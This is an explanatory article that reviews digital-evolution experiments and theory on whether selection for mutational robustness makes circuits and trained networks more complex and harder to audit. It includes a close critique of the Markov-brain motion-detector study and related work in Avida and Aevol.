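# Does selection for robustness make evolved and trained systems more complex and harder to understand?

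## What is mutational robustness, and how can it be selected for?

Mutational robustness is the capacity of an organism, program or circuit to keep working when its heritable description changes at random. Biologists study it because genes mutate and many mutations do harm, yet living things mostly survive. Since the late 1990s, theorists and experimenters have asked whether and how evolution makes organisms more robust. The question also bears on artificial neural networks, which engineers want to keep working when their internals or inputs change. People who study the internals of these networks worry that a system may survive damage by carrying extra parts, and that these parts may make it harder to understand.

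In *Evolution leads to a diversity of motion-detection neuronal circuits*, Tehrani-Saleh, LaBar and Adami (2018) hand-wrote a small circuit of logic gates that detects motion perfectly, so no change could improve its score. They then let copies of it evolve, and the descendants gained gates. The scoring rewarded neither extra gates nor the ability to withstand mutations, but the researchers attributed the growth to selection for mutational robustness. The way such experiments run helps explain how selection can favour a trait that the scoring doesn't reward.

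### Evolution inside a computer

In digital evolution, natural selection acts on data. Each individual has a genome, a string of symbols, and a fixed rule turns the genome into something that acts. In the motion-detector experiment, the individuals are Markov brains, which are networks of individual logic components. *Markov Brains* (2017), a technical introduction, contrasts them with ordinary neural networks, whose layers consist of nodes that all do the same thing. A Markov brain's genome is a list of bytes, numbers from 0 to 255. A gene begins wherever the pair 42, 213 occurs, and the bytes after it specify one logic gate's two input neurons, the neuron that receives its output, and the output for each of the four combinations of inputs.

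The computer scores every brain on its task. This score is the brain's fitness, and fitter brains leave more offspring on average. Offspring inherit their parent's genome with random mutations, which change the value of a byte or duplicate or delete a whole gene. Over thousands of generations, this process produces working circuits that no one designed.

Much of the evidence on robustness comes from another system, Avida, where the individuals are small programs that copy themselves. They compete for memory and processor time, so a program's fitness is essentially how fast it replicates. Experimenters can also give extra processor time to programs that perform certain logical operations.

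In either system, a mutation is neutral if it leaves fitness unchanged. A common measure of mutational robustness is v, the share of all single mutations that are neutral. Some studies instead use the average loss of fitness per mutation, and the two measures can give conflicting results.

### Why robustness pays

Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, use a thought experiment to show how selection can favor robustness. Two genotypes (particular genomes) replicate at the same speed, and half of all offspring carry a mutation. One mutation in ten is neutral in genotype A and one in five in genotype B, and all the others are lethal. Out of every hundred offspring, 55 of A's survive and 60 of B's. If descendants inherit their ancestor's neutral fraction, B's line grows roughly a tenth faster than A's each generation. Selection does not have to act on robustness directly,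 because the more robust line already loses fewer offspring to mutation. The advantage increases with the mutation rate, and when nearly every offspring carries a mutation, B's line grows twice as fast as A's.

The general version comes from Wilke, in *Selection for Fitness vs. Selection for Robustness in RNA Secondary Structure Folding*, a study of simulated RNA molecules. Suppose that a genome picks up U mutations per replication on average, and that a fraction v of them is neutral. Harmful mutations then arrive at an average rate of U(1 − v). If many sites mutate independently, each with a small probability, the chance that an offspring escapes every harmful mutation is close to exp(−U(1 − v)). Assume that offspring which fail to escape leave no descendants. A lineage with fitness w then grows at the rate

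w · exp(−U(1 − v)).

Consider a lineage with a fitness of 1.0 and a neutral fraction of 0.2, and a rival with a fitness of 0.9 and a neutral fraction of 0.6. At U = 0.1 mutations per replication, the fitter lineage grows at 0.92 and the rival at 0.86. At U = 1, the fitter lineage grows at 0.45 and the rival at 0.60. Their growth rates are equal when 0.4U = ln(1.0/0.9), which gives a U of about 0.26. Above that rate, or about one mutation per four replications, the rival wins despite its 10 per cent lower fitness.

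The exponential factor is replication robustness, the chance that an offspring keeps its parent's fitness, counting offspring that received no mutation at all. It is easy to confuse with the neutral fraction, v, but the difference matters for complexity because adding instructions that do nothing raises v without changing replication robustness. In a genome of 80 instructions, all of them vital, with a 1 per cent chance of an error in each, U is 0.8, v is 0, and replication robustness is about 0.45. Adding 320 instructions that do nothing makes four in five mutations neutral, so v rises to 0.8. But U rises to 4, so U(1 − v) is still 0.8 and an offspring is as likely to keep its parent's fitness as before.

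Growth therefore depends on the number of places where a mutation does harm. A lineage can lower that number by protecting its vulnerable parts or by getting rid of them. Ofria, Adami and Collier note in *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution* that a non-zero mutation rate creates pressure to shrink the target that mutations can hit. This arithmetic alone does not favour bigger systems over smaller ones.

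Mutations that are either harmless or fatal are of course a simplification. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, restates the theory for a smoother case, in which fitness falls away from a peak as a bell curve and each mutation is a small random step. If f is the height of the peak, d the number of dimensions in which a genotype can vary, and r the square of the ratio of step size to peak width, the population grows at the rate

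f · (2 / (2 + r + √(r² + 4r)))^(d/2).

With ten dimensions and steps a tenth as wide as the peak, the population grows at 61 per cent of the rate of its best member, because many offspring land on the slopes. On a peak twice as broad, it grows at 78 per cent of that rate. The population on the broader peak therefore grows faster even when that peak is a fifth lower.

### Survival of the flattest

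Wilke, Wang, Ofria and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, tested the prediction in Avida. They derived two populations from each of 40 ancestors and kept them in identical conditions, except that one mutated four times as often. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. Wilke and Adami add that the gap was more than tenfold in two of those pairs. The team then had the two programs in each of the 12 pairs compete directly over a range of mutation rates. The faster program won at low rates, but in all 12 pairs the slower one drove it to extinction once the rate was high enough.

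They called the effect "survival of the flattest", a name that comes from picturing fitness as height on a landscape. The fast program sits on a tall, narrow peak, so its mutants are much less fit, while the slow one sits on a low plateau where neighbouring genotypes are nearly as fit. Wilke said in Caltech's announcement that "organisms can trade replication speed for robustness against mutations".

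The result held in all twelve pairs, even though picking those with the largest speed gaps made the test harder for the robust programs. When the speed gap is smaller, a small difference in robustness is enough to offset it. Wilke simulated a population of 1,000 RNA molecules, each 62 letters long, in which one folded shape replicated 10 per cent faster than another. The slower shape took over once the error rate passed about 2 per cent per letter, or some 1.2 errors per molecule. By the growth formula, that crossover corresponds to a gap of only about eight percentage points in the neutral fraction. Even when Wilke introduced a single molecule of the slower shape into an established population of the faster one at high error rates, it spread in a sizeable share of the runs.

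Evidence from living things came more slowly. In 2003 Wilke and Adami acknowledged that virologists had no clear experimental case of selection for mutational robustness. In *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability* (2006), Lenski, Barrick and Ofria cited an RNA virus that had lost robustness while evolving in conditions where several virus particles infected each cell. The particles compensated for one another's defects, so selection no longer maintained each particle's tolerance of mutations. Harris cites a 2007 virus experiment as confirmation of the flattest effect, and *Quasispecies dynamics with time lags and periodic fluctuations in replication* (2024) lists viroids, which are small infectious RNAs, alongside computer programs as empirical evidence. The basic effect looks well supported, and it is strongest where mutation rates are very high, as in RNA viruses and many digital experiments.

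### Robustness at no cost

Populations can also become more robust when every viable genotype is equally fit. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen worked out the theory in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999). They took all the genotypes that share one high fitness and linked any two that differ by a single mutation, forming a neutral network (a map of possible genomes, unrelated to neural networks). The more neighbours an individual has on the network, the more of its possible mutations are harmless, so fewer of its offspring are lost to harmful ones. Over time, the population gathers in the densely connected parts of the network.

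A network of three genotypes in a row is enough to show it. The middle genotype has two neutral neighbours and each end has one, so an even spread of the population would give an average of 1.33. Under selection and mutation a large population instead settles with 41 per cent of its viable members in the middle and 29 per cent at each end, and the average rises to 1.41. In general the average number of neutral neighbours approaches the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every joined pair and a 0 elsewhere. (Here that eigenvalue is the square root of 2.)

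Van Nimwegen and colleagues checked this on simulated RNA molecules of 18 letters, using a neutral network of 51,028 sequences that all fold into one shape. A sequence on that network has 12.0 neutral neighbours on average, out of 54 possible single mutants. The evolving population settled at an average of 15.7, which is 31 per cent higher and matches the value predicted from the eigenvalue. The effect depends on population size multiplied by mutation rate. When the product is well below 1, the whole population shares one genotype at a time and wanders over the network at random, so no extra robustness evolves. In the simulations, the full effect appeared when the product was above about 500.

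Altenberg (2015), in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, adds that a genotype's share of the population depends on its position in the network as well as on its number of neutral neighbours. Mutational robustness also cannot evolve under "house of cards" mutation, where a mutant's properties bear no relation to its parent's. This fits the thought experiment about A and B, in which the outcome depended on descendants inheriting the neutral fraction.

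### What robust genomes look like

This theory doesn't specify how a genome becomes robust, which is what matters for the question of complexity. Edlund and Adami (2004), in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, traced lines of descent in digital organisms as they adapted to a high mutation rate. The average effect of a single mutation shrank, until in many cases up to 30 per cent of mutations were neutral. Early on, two mutations together tended to do less damage than their separate effects would suggest, as happens when both disrupt the same function and the second can do little further harm. In the robust descendants, mutations acted independently on average. Edlund and Adami interpret this as a recoding of the genome that disentangled vital stretches from one another, often slowing replication.

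Such recoding need not lengthen the genome. Wilke and Adami point out that digital organisms become more robust at high mutation rates even when the experimenter fixes genome length. The change can involve redundancy (more than one part able to do the same job) and the loss of highly optimised functions. They acknowledge that no one had a good understanding of what makes such a genome robust.

Ofria and colleagues ran populations at a fixed length of 100 instructions, with error rates of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 per cent per copied instruction. Higher error rates produced higher neutral fractions. But in all three conditions the neutral fraction fell slowly during evolution because useful code filled sites that had been idle, so gaining functions reduced robustness.

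A later, larger experiment also found that high mutation rates favoured robustness. Elena and Sanjuán (2008), in *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, evolved 180 Avida lineages under three mutation rates and three population sizes, and kept the 62 whose dominant programs could perform all four rewarded tasks. In the most robust program, which evolved at two mutations per genome per replication, 39.9 per cent of mutations were neutral, compared with 10.4 per cent in the most fragile, which evolved at a tenth of that rate. Across the 62 programs, more robust programs tended to have slightly lower fitness, but the correlation was weak.

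A high neutral fraction is still poor proof that selection favoured robustness. In 2017 LaBar and Adami, in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, compared Avida populations of 100 individuals, the same size as the motion-detector populations, with populations of 10,000. In the typical small-population genotype 40 per cent of mutations were neutral, compared with 26 per cent in the typical large-population one. The difference arose because chance losses prevented small populations from staying on peaks surrounded by slightly harmful mutations, not because robust types outcompeted fragile ones. Measured by the average fitness of a single mutant, the two groups were equally robust.

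### From genomes to trained networks

An artificial neural network consists of units connected by weights. Each unit computes a number from the numbers it receives, and each weight sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next. Gradient training adjusts the weights to lower the network's error. For example, a network with a single weight, which multiplies the input, might be trained to turn an input of 2 into an output of 6. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the direction in which changing the weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8 and the output to 3.6, and further steps bring the weight close to 3. Training a large network adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way.

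Training a network involves no population and no random mutations that affect whether offspring survive, so the growth formula does not automatically apply. Harris similarly argues that the survival-of-the-flattest model is wrong for AI systems that deliberately design their own successors, because it assumes that mutations have no preferred direction, as is reasonable for DNA. If robustness adds complexity to trained networks, something other than survival of the flattest may well be responsible.

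The kind of perturbation a network is robust to also matters. A perturbation to inputs changes what the system receives, such as a few pixels of a photograph. A perturbation to weights changes the strength of connections, say from 3 to 2.9, and a perturbation to units removes whole parts of the network. Mutation in a Markov brain resembles a change of weights when a new byte rewires a gate, and the removal of a unit when a gene is lost, but it never changes the inputs. Tolerance of one kind of change might still bring tolerance of another. Lenski and colleagues describe a hypothesis that mutational robustness in organisms is a by-product of mechanisms that cope with a changing environment and also happen to compensate for many mutations.

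Engineers often train models directly to tolerate altered inputs. In adversarial training, they search for a change to the input, within a set limit, that makes the model fail, and then train the model on the altered input. For example, if shifting each pixel of a cat photograph by at most 3 per cent of its range makes the model classify it as a dog, they add the altered photograph to the training data with the label "cat".

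To researchers who study the insides of networks, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, the numbers that its units produce for that input. "This text is in French" is a feature of a language model if some weighted sum of activations is high for French text and low for other text. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, three features fit into two units if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, it registers as 1 and each of the others as −0.5, and the network can discard negative values. When two are present at that strength, each registers as only 0.5. This interference is small as long as the features seldom occur together.

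Under superposition, a single unit may respond to several unrelated things, so examining units one at a time is a poor way to learn what a network represents. To separate the mixed features, researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For the two units described above, the dictionary would have three entries, and a pair of activations might be rewritten as "second feature at strength 1, the others off".

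A circuit is the set of parts and connections that carries out a given behaviour; in a trained network, it is a subgraph. Suppose a language model has processed the name "Anna Smith" and, when "Anna" appears again, continues with "Smith". Two components can be enough for this. One marks each word with the word before it, and the other finds the word marked "Anna" and copies it to the output. Researchers can test this explanation with an ablation, or knockout, in which they overwrite the copying component's output with zero or an average value and check whether "Smith" disappears. The proposed circuit's faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when researchers overwrite everything outside the circuit. Ablation can mislead if another component makes up for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair, because "Smith" still appears and the ablated component seems to play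 no role.

### Two questions in one

The worry about robust systems combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that pressure to tolerate perturbation makes a system more complex by some stated measure, such as the number of gates. The second is that this added complexity makes the system harder to audit, which means working out from its insides how it produces its behaviour, well enough to check it.

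A motion detector could have three copies of every gate, wired so that any one copy suffices. It would have three times as many parts, but someone with the wiring diagram would understand it in a few minutes. Someone who could only remove one gate at a time would find it much harder to understand. If an essential gate is one whose removal lowers the circuit's performance, this circuit has none, even though it detects motion. Half a dozen gates that each serve several purposes could easily take longer to explain than this circuit.

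## What did the evolved motion detectors show?

Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues presented their motion-detector study at the 2018 Conference on Artificial Life in Tokyo. They wanted to know how much circuits for the same function can vary, and why evolution produces one rather than another. Motion detection suited this purpose because neuroscientists already had a simple circuit for it, which the researchers could compare with the evolved ones.

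### Detecting motion with a few gates

In the 1950s Werner Reichardt and Bernhard Hassenstein, who were studying how a weevil perceives movement, proposed the circuit now known as the Reichardt detector. It works by delaying one signal and comparing it with another. Suppose a spot of light moves from left to right across two neighbouring receptors, so that the left one responds first and the right one a moment later. If the circuit delays the left signal by that moment, the two signals arrive together and their product is positive. If the spot moves from right to left, the delay pushes the signals further apart and the product is zero. The full detector has a mirror-image half for leftward motion and subtracts one product from the other:

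output = L(before) × R(now) − R(before) × L(now).

In the experiment, each of the two receptors is on or off at two successive moments, which makes 16 possible patterns. The notation 10→01 means that only the left receptor is on at first and only the right one afterwards. The formula gives +1 for three patterns (10→01, 10→11 and 11→01), −1 for their mirror images, and 0 for the other ten, which the researchers class as stationary.

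Each Markov brain had 16 neurons, a number that stayed fixed during evolution. Each neuron was either on or off. Two received the input, two gave the answer, and the other twelve were available for intermediate steps. A gate's output takes effect at the next time step. It can be 0 or 1 for each of the four combinations of its two inputs, so there are 16 kinds of gate. They include AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and NAND, which outputs 0 only in that case. COPY and NOT use only one of their inputs, which COPY repeats and NOT reverses. Several gates can write to the same neuron, and in binary versions, according to *Markov Brains*, that neuron fires if any of them outputs 1.

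A brain signaled rightward motion by firing both answer neurons, a stationary pattern by firing only one, and leftward motion by firing neither. The researchers chose this code because detectors evolved faster with it than with the others they tried in preliminary runs. A brain earned 10 points for each motion pattern it classified correctly and 3 for each stationary one, with no penalty for errors. The researchers rescaled the maximum score of 90 to 100. Because motion patterns earned more points, a brain that always answered "stationary" earned only a third of the maximum, even though it was right on 10 of the 16 patterns.

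Four gates are enough for a perfect score. Two COPY gates store the left and right signals for one time step. An AND gate turns on one answer neuron if the stored left signal and the current right signal are both present. A NAND gate turns on the other answer neuron unless the stored right signal and the current left signal are both present. The number of answer neurons firing is always one more than the output of the Reichardt formula.

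### Detectors evolved from scratch

In the first run, Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues evolved 100 separate populations of 100 brains each. Each genome started as 5,000 random bytes, into which they inserted four of the byte pairs that begin a gene. A brain's chance of reproducing was proportional to its score, and the best 5 per cent always carried over to the next generation.

At the end they took one top-scoring brain from each population, and 75 of the 100 classified all 16 patterns correctly. The researchers removed each gate from these 75 brains in turn and scored the brain again. The number of essential gates ranged from 2 to 10, with a mean of 4.82. Redundant gates, whose removal cost nothing, were more numerous still. (A count of two essential gates does not mean that two gates can do the job, because a gate with a working backup doesn't count as essential.)

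The same six kinds of gate were the most common among both the essential and the redundant gates. This might mean that the redundant gates were backups for the essential ones, but the researchers acknowledge that these kinds of gate might just be easy to add to a circuit without disrupting it.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) also found surplus gates in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, which evolved motion detectors in a similar set-up to test a tool for tracing information flow. This time 98 of 100 populations produced a perfect detector. Not counting duplicate gates, the detectors had between 4 and 17 gates, with a mean of 7.92, of which an average of 5.23 were essential. About a third of the distinct gates were therefore redundant, a smaller share than in 2018. The share may be smaller largely because the 2019 totals exclude exact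 copies.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami also evolved brains to identify which of five directions a sound came from. This task was harder, and only 71 of 100 populations solved it perfectly. The successful brains had more essential gates than the motion detectors, 7.13 on average, but fewer redundant ones, about 2 compared with 2.7. The task seems to affect the number of essential gates much more than the number of redundant ones.

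### Starting from a perfect detector

One possible reason for the extra gates is historical accident. A population may find a roundabout solution early and then be unable to simplify it, because every step towards a simpler circuit lowers the score. To test this, Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues wrote a simple Reichardt detector by hand, used it as the ancestor of 100 new populations, and evolved them under the same protocol. If accident explained the complexity, these populations should have stayed simple.

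They gained essential gates instead, although no change could raise their score. This is good evidence that detectors don't need a messy start to become complicated. However, the researchers had expected growth under two other explanations, that selection favours robustness to mutation or that gates accumulate because nothing removes them. Counting gates could not distinguish between these, so the researchers also measured how much losing gates harmed each brain.

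They calculated mutational sensitivity by multiplying the average loss of fitness from removing one gate by the number of gates in the brain. This equals the sum of the losses from removing each gate in turn. In the four-gate detector described above, removing the NAND gate loses 57 of the 90 points and removing each of the other three loses 33, so the sum is 156.

The sum is a fairer measure than the share of gates that can be removed without loss. Adding a fifth gate that does nothing raises that share from zero to 20 per cent and lowers the average loss from 39 points to 31, but the detector is no safer and the sum stays at 156. If mutation disables each gate with the same small probability p, offspring lose on average about p times the sum. An idle gate cannot reduce that loss, just as adding instructions that do nothing cannot improve replication robustness.

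Adding a second copy of the AND gate makes the detector safer, because losing either copy is now harmless and the sum falls to 123. But it also cuts the number of essential gates from four to three. The observed growth in essential gates therefore can't consist of plain backups, which is easy to miss if the growth is explained only as "redundancy".

A detector can still both gain essential gates and become less sensitive if its function is spread across more gates. For example, two NOT gates can replace the NAND gate. One reverses the stored right signal, the other reverses the current left signal, and both write to the same answer neuron. The detector still scores 90 and now has five gates, all essential. But removing either NOT gate lowers the score by only 19 points, so the sum falls from 156 to 137. This example shows that the two findings are compatible, although it is not one of the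 evolved circuits.

Most of the evolved brains were less sensitive than their hand-written ancestor, but some were more sensitive, which is hard to explain by selection for robustness. Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues suggest that these brains may have evolved protection against several mutations at once, or that some of the change was not adaptive. The 2018 measure covers only the loss of single gates, but *Markov Brains* describes a way to test the first suggestion by plotting average fitness after one, two, three or more simultaneous mutations.

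### Did selection for robustness cause the growth?

The researchers write in their abstract that selection for mutational robustness led to the gain in complexity. The evidence better supports the more careful statement in their discussion, which attributes the gain to "either non-adaptive evolution or selection for functional redundancy".

Selection for robustness was certainly possible. The point mutation rate was 0.5 per cent, which in other Markov-brain experiments applies to each byte at each replication. Assuming the same here, and with about nine bytes that matter in each gene, each gate has roughly a 4.4 per cent chance of being mutated per replication. If every such mutation disabled the gate, the four-gate detector would lose an average of 7.6 per cent of its fitness per generation. A spare copy of one gate would reduce that loss by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points.

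In a population of 100, chance tends to outweigh advantages much smaller than 1 per cent, so selection could favour a spare copy, but not strongly. The theory of neutral networks also places this population in an intermediate range. The working bytes undergo about 0.18 mutations per replication, so population size times mutation rate is about 18. Van Nimwegen and colleagues expect no extra robustness when this product is below 1, and their RNA simulations showed the full effect at about 500.

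The mutation settings alone could have produced growth. Genes were duplicated at a rate of 5 per cent and deleted at a rate of 2 per cent. If these are chances per replication, a lineage free of selection gains, on average, three more genes than it loses in every hundred replications. Point mutations silence some genes by changing either of their two opening bytes, but the imbalance still tends to increase the number of gates.

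The researchers probably didn't choose these rates with this test in mind. Tehrani-Saleh's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Fundamental Neural Circuits for Cognition in Silico* (2021), used the same two rates in experiments on collision avoidance and on judging the length of sounds. But Markov brains can also be evolved with equal rates. *Markov Brains* gives 20 per cent as the typical chance of each of duplication and deletion, with limits on genome size, and *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (2021) describes a later set-up in which the two rates are also equal.

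Nothing favoured simpler brains either, because extra gates carried no fitness penalty. Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that a penalty would have produced simpler brains, although they add that real brains do not seem to minimise their wiring. *Markov Brains* likewise warns that having more components may not reflect function when there is no penalty for adding them.

The drop in sensitivity doesn't settle whether selection for robustness made the brains more complex. A simple hand-written circuit has few or no backups, so its sensitivity has plenty of room to fall. Duplication adds backups whether or not selection favours them, and a duplicated gate makes the brain more robust as soon as it appears. Growth and robustness would therefore tend to go together even if duplication caused both. Extra gates can also become essential by chance, when a later mutation damages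 the original gate and leaves the circuit dependent on the new one.

It is also unclear how long these processes had to work. The researchers write that they ran the experiment for 10,000 generations, but their table of settings lists 2,000. Three surplus genes per hundred replications would add up to 300 over 10,000 generations or 60 over 2,000, before losses to point mutation. The thesis reprints the study with the same discrepancy.

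### The missing controls

Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues report no runs at a lower mutation rate. They think such runs would probably have produced less complex circuits, but say the size of the effect is unknown. Its direction isn't obvious either, because *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms* found that organisms in Avida had smaller genomes at higher point mutation rates.

The thesis adds no controls to the original experiment. Tehrani-Saleh mentions trying a different scoring method, in which each brain was tested on a fixed number of patterns drawn equally from the three classes. The evolutionary outcomes differed, but not in ways that mattered for the published results. This is somewhat reassuring about the scoring, but it does not explain why the number of gates increased. The 2019 study cannot explain the increase either, because it has no hand-written ancestor and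 does not compare mutation rates.

A good first step would be to repeat the hand-written-ancestor experiment with equal rates of duplication and deletion, and again with deletion more common. If the imbalance caused the growth, there should be less growth or none. Two of the three researchers, LaBar and Adami, had already done something similar in Avida. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* (2016), they started from a program of 15 instructions and evolved populations of between 10 and 10,000 for 250,000 generations. With insertions and deletions equally common, the median genome grew to 35 instructions in the surviving populations of 10 and to 36 in those of 10,000.

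The small populations' genomes grew mostly by accumulating slightly harmful insertions that selection was too weak to remove, while the large populations' genomes grew through rare beneficial insertions. LaBar and Adami then made deletions nine times as common as insertions, without changing their combined rate. The small populations lost their advantage in evolving complexity, but the large ones still evolved larger genomes and new abilities. Genome growth in the small populations had therefore depended on how common insertions were relative to deletions.

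The motion detector experiment needs a control for mutation rate, like the one in Elena and Sanjuán's Avida experiment, where rates spanned a hundredfold range. The point mutation rate should vary while the duplication and deletion rates stay the same. Low-mutation runs should also last longer, so that lineages at every rate experience a similar number of point mutations. Otherwise, circuits in those runs might be simpler only because they had fewer mutations. If selection for robustness caused the increase in essential gates, the increase should still be larger at high rates after this correction.

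Another useful comparison is a lineage with no competition, in which the experimenter would repeatedly mutate a single brain and accept every mutant that still scores 90. Such a lineage would gain gates and backups only because mutation supplies them. If competing populations ended up with more gates and lower sensitivity than these solitary lineages, the difference would directly estimate what selection for robustness contributed. Van Nimwegen and colleagues similarly compared the robustness of an evolving RNA population with the average over its neutral network.

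A small fitness penalty for each gate would also help. By the estimate above, a spare copy raises fitness by at most 1.6 to 2.8 per cent in a four-gate detector. With a penalty of 1 per cent per gate, idle gates would lower fitness, but the best backups would still raise it. If the evolved brains still had more gates than their ancestor under that penalty, the idea that gates accumulate because nothing selects against them would be a much weaker explanation.

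## Why do other evolution experiments find that robustness favours simplicity?

In several other evolution experiments, the most robust systems were the simple ones. Some of these experiments included comparisons that the motion-detector study lacked, such as lineages that evolved without competing. The results differ partly because researchers measured robustness in different ways. The size of the starting circuits and the kinds of mutation also seem to matter.

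### Circuits that shed working gates

Milano, Pagliuca and Nolfi (2017), in *Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity*, evolved logic circuits to compute five-bit even parity, that is, to output 1 when an even number of the five inputs are 1. Each genome described 400 gates of four kinds (OR, AND, NAND and NOR) and specified which gate gave the answer. A circuit's fitness was the share of the 32 input patterns that it got right. The genome's length never changed, but most of the 400 gates had no path to the output. The researchers counted a gate as working only if it had such a path, so a backup gate could count as working without being essential.

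In one of their algorithms, 20 parents each produced one mutated offspring, and the best 20 of the 40 circuits survived. When no offspring improves on its parent, the parents whose offspring keep their fitness gain ground, so competition favours robustness. Across 600 evolved circuits, the rank correlation between the share of offspring that kept their parent's fitness and the number of working gates was −0.90. (At −1, the more robust of any two circuits would always have fewer working gates.)

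According to the growth formula, a circuit can become more robust just by using fewer gates, without any backups, because fewer mutations then hit its working gates. A genome consisted of 1,201 numbers, and at the best setting each had a 2 per cent chance of mutating, so an offspring received about 24 mutations. About 95 per cent of single mutations were neutral, so the formula predicts that exp(−24 × 0.0485), or 31 per cent, of offspring will escape harm. The researchers measured 35 per cent. A circuit with 61 working gates receives about 3.7 mutations in those gates, while one with 43 receives about 2.6.

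Milano and colleagues report that only 0.52 per cent of the mutations that hit working gates were neutral, but this figure can't be right as printed. About a tenth of the gates were working, so if nearly every mutation to them were harmful, about 10 per cent of all mutations would be harmful, not 5 per cent. Going by the other numbers, roughly half of the mutations to working gates were neutral, so 0.52 may be a fraction rather than a percentage. Even so, small size accounts for most of the robustness, because nine mutations in ten landed on idle gates.

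The evidence that competition made the circuits small is weaker. In a second algorithm, a single parent produced ten offspring and the best of the eleven became the next parent, so robust parents had no fragile rivals to outcompete. When circuits first solved the task, they had 61.0 working gates with competition and 61.8 without. They then shrank to 48.9 and 44.8 gates, and the final sizes did not differ significantly. Milano and colleagues also attribute the shrinkage to neutral changes, which removed working gates slightly more often than they added them (1.59 per cent of cases against 1.38). The supply of mutations therefore favoured smaller circuits here, whereas it favoured larger ones in the motion-detector experiment.

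The first perfect circuits from the competing populations look more robust than those from the single-parent algorithm, but the difference may come from the mutation rates. In the competing populations, 23.8 per cent of the circuits' offspring kept the parent's fitness, compared with 14.3 per cent for the single-parent algorithm. However, the single-parent algorithm worked best at a mutation rate of 3 per cent, and the competing populations at 2 per cent. The researchers probably measured each group at its own rate. If so, the higher rate alone would cut 23.8 per cent to about 12.

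*Robustness to Faults Promotes Evolvability* (Milano and Nolfi, 2016) provides a better test of competition, using circuits of up to 256 gates and four-bit parity as the task. Milano and Nolfi took 30 populations of 20 evolved circuits and continued evolving them for 100,000 generations, keeping only offspring that computed exactly the same function as before. In one version, an offspring replaced a randomly chosen member of the population, so lineages competed. In the other, it could replace only its own parent. Most circuits shrank when lineages competed and grew when they did not.

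This is close to the solitary-lineage comparison that would help to explain the motion detectors. Here, competition made circuits smaller than mutation alone would have. Circuits would be expected to grow without competition, because there are far more ways to wire a large circuit than a small one. The single-parent circuits of 2017 may have shrunk because they started at about 62 working gates, more than random drift would maintain. The single-parent circuits of 2016 averaged 30 working gates if they had solved the task and 18 if they had not.

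"Simple" is also relative in these experiments. Three of the available gates can together compute the parity of two bits, so a designer could build five-bit parity from four of these three-gate units, or 12 gates. The evolved circuits still had about four times that number after they had shrunk.

### When gates fail during operation

In their main experiment, Milano and Nolfi added a second kind of perturbation, in which each gate could fail and give the wrong output while the circuit was running. The chance of failure started at 30 per cent and varied between 4 and 80 per cent, rising when circuits coped well and falling when they did not. They tested every circuit once without faults and 200 times with them. A circuit's fitness was the average of its fault-free score and its mean score on the worst quarter of the faulty trials.

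From generation 6,000 onwards, circuits evolved with faults had more working gates than circuits evolved without them. They also solved the task slightly more often, in 60 per cent of runs compared with 50 per cent. Successful circuits tend to be larger, but by the averages above, the extra successes would add only about one gate to the mean, so something about the faults themselves favoured larger circuits.

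These larger circuits were less robust to mutation overall. In them, 89.3 per cent of single mutations were neutral, compared with 94.3 per cent in the circuits evolved without faults. Milano and Nolfi argue that the larger circuits were still "genuinely robust", because they tolerated a larger share of the mutations that hit working gates. They report that 2.1 per cent of these mutations were neutral in the larger circuits, compared with 1.0 per cent in the circuits evolved without faults.

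But the neutral, harmful and beneficial percentages for working gates add up to only 9.7 in the larger circuits and 5.1 in the smaller ones, so they appear to be shares of all mutations. If so, mutations hit working gates nearly twice as often in the larger circuits, and about the same share of those hits did no harm in both groups (21 and 20 per cent). The experiment is decent evidence that failing parts favour larger circuits, but weak evidence that these circuits withstand mutations better.

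### The complexity ratchet

Complexity can also grow when both fitness and robustness favour simplicity. In *The complexity ratchet*, Liard, Parsons and colleagues (2020) gave digital organisms a task that a single gene can solve, and most populations became complex anyway. They used Aevol, a simulator that imitates bacterial DNA with genomes that are rings of binary symbols. Mutations can flip, insert or delete a few symbols, or duplicate, delete, invert or move long stretches.

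Each gene in Aevol encodes a protein, which the simulator represents as a triangle on a line from 0 to 1. The triangle's position and width describe the protein's function, and its height describes how strongly the protein activates or inhibits that function. Aevol adds the triangles together and compares the resulting outline with a target. The better the match, the higher the fitness, up to a maximum of 1. Experimenters normally use a complicated curve as the target, but Liard and colleagues used a single triangle.

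They evolved 300 populations of 1,024 organisms each, 100 populations at each of three mutation rates, for 270,000 generations. They then took the best final organism from each population and examined its ancestor at generation 250,000. They classified an organism as simple if all its proteins had the same position and width, since the triangles representing such proteins always add up to one triangle, and as complex otherwise. By this measure, 229 of the 300 organisms were complex. Their mean fitness was 0.42, compared with 0.99 for the simple organisms.

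Robustness doesn't explain this outcome. When the researchers generated ten million offspring from each ancestor, the simple organisms were more likely to pass on their fitness intact at all three mutation rates. Undirected mutation doesn't explain it either. When the researchers switched selection off in ten populations descended from a typical complex organism, complex organisms disappeared within 10,000 generations. Complexity therefore needed selection, even though simple organisms were much fitter.

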